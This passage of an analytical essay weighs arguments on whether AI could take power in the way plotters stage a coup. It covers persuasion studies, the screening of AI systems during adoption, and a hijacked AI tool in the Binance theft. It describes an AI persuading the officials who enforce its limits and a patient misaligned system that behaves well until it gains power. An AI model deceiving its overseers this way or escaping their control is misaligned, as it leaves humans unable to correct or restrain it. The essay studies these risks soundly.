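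Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing without limit, but they dispute that this growth will give AI power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans have almost the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but are vastly more powerful, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so Kapoor and Narayanan compare an AI acting alone with people who also have AI. They think chess gives the wrong intuition because it rewards very fast calculation, which few real tasks do. Institutions can also keep a capable system from becoming powerful by giving it only the access its task requires, auditing its work, and installing automatic cut-offs.

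Their follow-up guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology adds that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system. An AI could rewrite its own design repeatedly and still need someone else's permission to use a laboratory or a bank.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is the fullest reply from the other camp. The group, which shares much of Yudkowsky and Soares's concern, thinks that talking about power instead of intelligence obscures the danger. It cites a tongue-in-cheek paper that uses the same style of argument to prove that no machine can be larger than a human because size is hard to define, even though a jumbo jet is larger. The group also doubts that outside limits would hold, because a company with superintelligent AI could use it to influence the bureaucracies that impose them. It says that access controls and audits stop ordinary criminals,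 but that no government relies on them alone against a foreign intelligence service, and that governments also check whether their own employees are loyal.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the two sides largely talk past each other. The AI Futures Project had argued that AI should be able to surpass humans at forecasting and persuasion because evolution gave humans no special talent for either. Kapoor and Narayanan had never claimed that biology sets the limit. They compare AI with people who can use AI, so in their view better AI improves the performance of both.

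The main question is how far an AI could influence the people who enforce the limits on it. If it could persuade the official who grants permission, the limit would no longer be outside its control. Coup history supports Kapoor and Narayanan here, because badly placed plotters have usually failed to win the cooperation they needed, though they had only ordinary human powers of persuasion. Kapoor and Narayanan also exclude military AI from their analysis, so their reassurance doesn't cover the military, which decides most coups.

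Other critics think Yudkowsky and Soares have not made their case. A review in Lawfare lists three questions the book leaves open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that nobody could test such predictions. This objection is somewhat persuasive against the chess argument, because if any gap in the argument can be filled by saying that a cleverer mind would find a way, no evidence about armies or institutions could count against it.

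The third route may not require superhuman intelligence. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs of human ability could overpower people once they rivaled them in numbers and resources. It compares the AIs to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who want to bring down civilization and can act only through the internet. But the AIs would run on chips and electricity that people supply, so at first their numbers would depend on the people they were trying to overpower. Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that the most radical kinds of disempowerment require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

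### What persuasion experiments measure

Whether an AI could win over insiders depends partly on how persuasive it is. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, ran three experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Participants talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The most persuasive combination of training and instructions moved people by about 16 points on average compared with a control group, and by about 26 points if they had disagreed at the start. In a follow-up a month later, more than a third of the conversations' effect remained. Tailoring the argument to the individual added little. Supplying many factual claims worked better, although the most persuasive models also made more false claims.

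People seem harder to persuade when they have already thought about a choice. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had about 2,300 Americans talk with a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland found effects of around 10 points.

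Kapoor and Narayanan make a narrower prediction, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They complain that subjects in many persuasion tests have nothing to lose. In one 2024 study, the tests with more at stake asked people to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do anyway. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why persuasion should stop at the human level. It says that someone who had only met the people of one village would not have predicted anyone as persuasive as Ronald Reagan.

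*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) comes closer to testing this prediction. Quiz takers were paid for correct answers while a persuader tried to steer them towards a particular answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding. Quiz takers followed the AI about 8 percentage points more often. When it argued for wrong answers, their accuracy fell by about 15 points, roughly twice as much as with human persuaders. They lost money by listening, which counts against Kapoor and Narayanan. But the human persuaders had no special training, and the quiz takers stood to lose only small sums and didn't know they were acting against their own interests, whereas an officer who joins a coup knows he may be put to death if it fails.

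Changing someone's opinion is also different from changing what that person expects armed colleagues to do. The undecided officer in the earlier example needed a 62.5 percent chance of success before joining, whether or not the officer hated the president. A chatbot could therefore win the political argument completely without changing the officer's decision.

To change the decision, the AI would have to change the officer's estimate of what the others will do. Raising every commander's estimate by 16 points, from 40 percent to 56, would take remarkable persuasion, but nobody would join because the estimate would still be below the threshold. If the plotters' reputation for purges lowered the threshold to 42 percent, the same increase would lead every commander to join.

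An outsider would probably find it harder to raise the estimate than a general would. In the earlier example, the chief of staff's announcement was three times as likely in a coup that succeeds as in one that fails. An outside AI with nothing to lose might send the same message in either case, so say its ratio is only 1.1:

(40 ÷ 60) × 1.1 ≈ 0.73, or a 42 percent chance of success

Even an eloquent message barely changes the officer's estimate. An AI could gain credibility by impersonating a general, but real commanders could contradict it, as commanders contradicted the Turkish plotters in 2016. It might do better by talking to all the commanders at once and learning what each would do if the others moved. It could then pass on true information, but it would still have to persuade them to believe it, and each conversation would give one more person the chance to report the plot.

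Researchers could safely test part of this by having groups of ten strangers play a game in which joining benefits a player only if at least six others join. An AI would advise each player in private. Half the groups would not know who the AI was, and the organisers would introduce it to the other half as the group's official adviser. If position matters as much for an AI as it seems to for officers, the same words should lead many more groups to succeed when the AI is introduced as the official adviser.

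### Getting inside first

An AI that can't persuade insiders from outside might still become an insider if an organisation adopts it. Kapoor and Narayanan think the way organisations adopt AI guards against this, because they give a system important work only after it has done less important work reliably. A system that took its instructions too literally, or broke the law to follow them, would fail long before a ministry adopted it.

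This screening works best against careless systems. Suppose an AI has to pass through ten levels of increasingly important work, and each level exposes a careless misaligned system 30 percent of the time. Only about 3 percent of the careless ones reach the top:

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03

A patient system that behaves perfectly until it reaches a position of power passes every screening. If a hundred careless systems and five patient ones are screened, about three careless ones and all five patient ones get through. Rulers have the same problem with their armies. They choose the commanders of their guards with great care, but in 2023 the commander of Niger's presidential guard overthrew the president.

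Kapoor and Narayanan treat this kind of deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine an AI system's internals, which no president can do with a general, and better AI also helps them detect deception. The AI Futures Project has less confidence in this screening because it expects the least cautious organisations to set the pace of adoption. It points out that in 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI developers. Its forecasts depend on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, and slow adoption in hospitals would not protect anyone from the resulting risks.

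An intruder can also skip the screening, since attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything, as Kapoor and Narayanan noted in May 2026. In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported that Binance's investigation found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

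The hackers had no role at Binance, so they took over something that already had one. The theft gives some support to the idea that outsiders can gain an inside position without anyone granting it to them, and that each AI tool an institution trusts is one more position to capture. The example is limited because the outsiders were people, apparently backed by a state, and because we don't know how many similar attempts failed unnoticed. Theft also requires much less cooperation than governing. The thieves needed Binance's systems to accept their instructions only until the money was gone, whereas coup plotters need soldiers and officials to keep obeying them.
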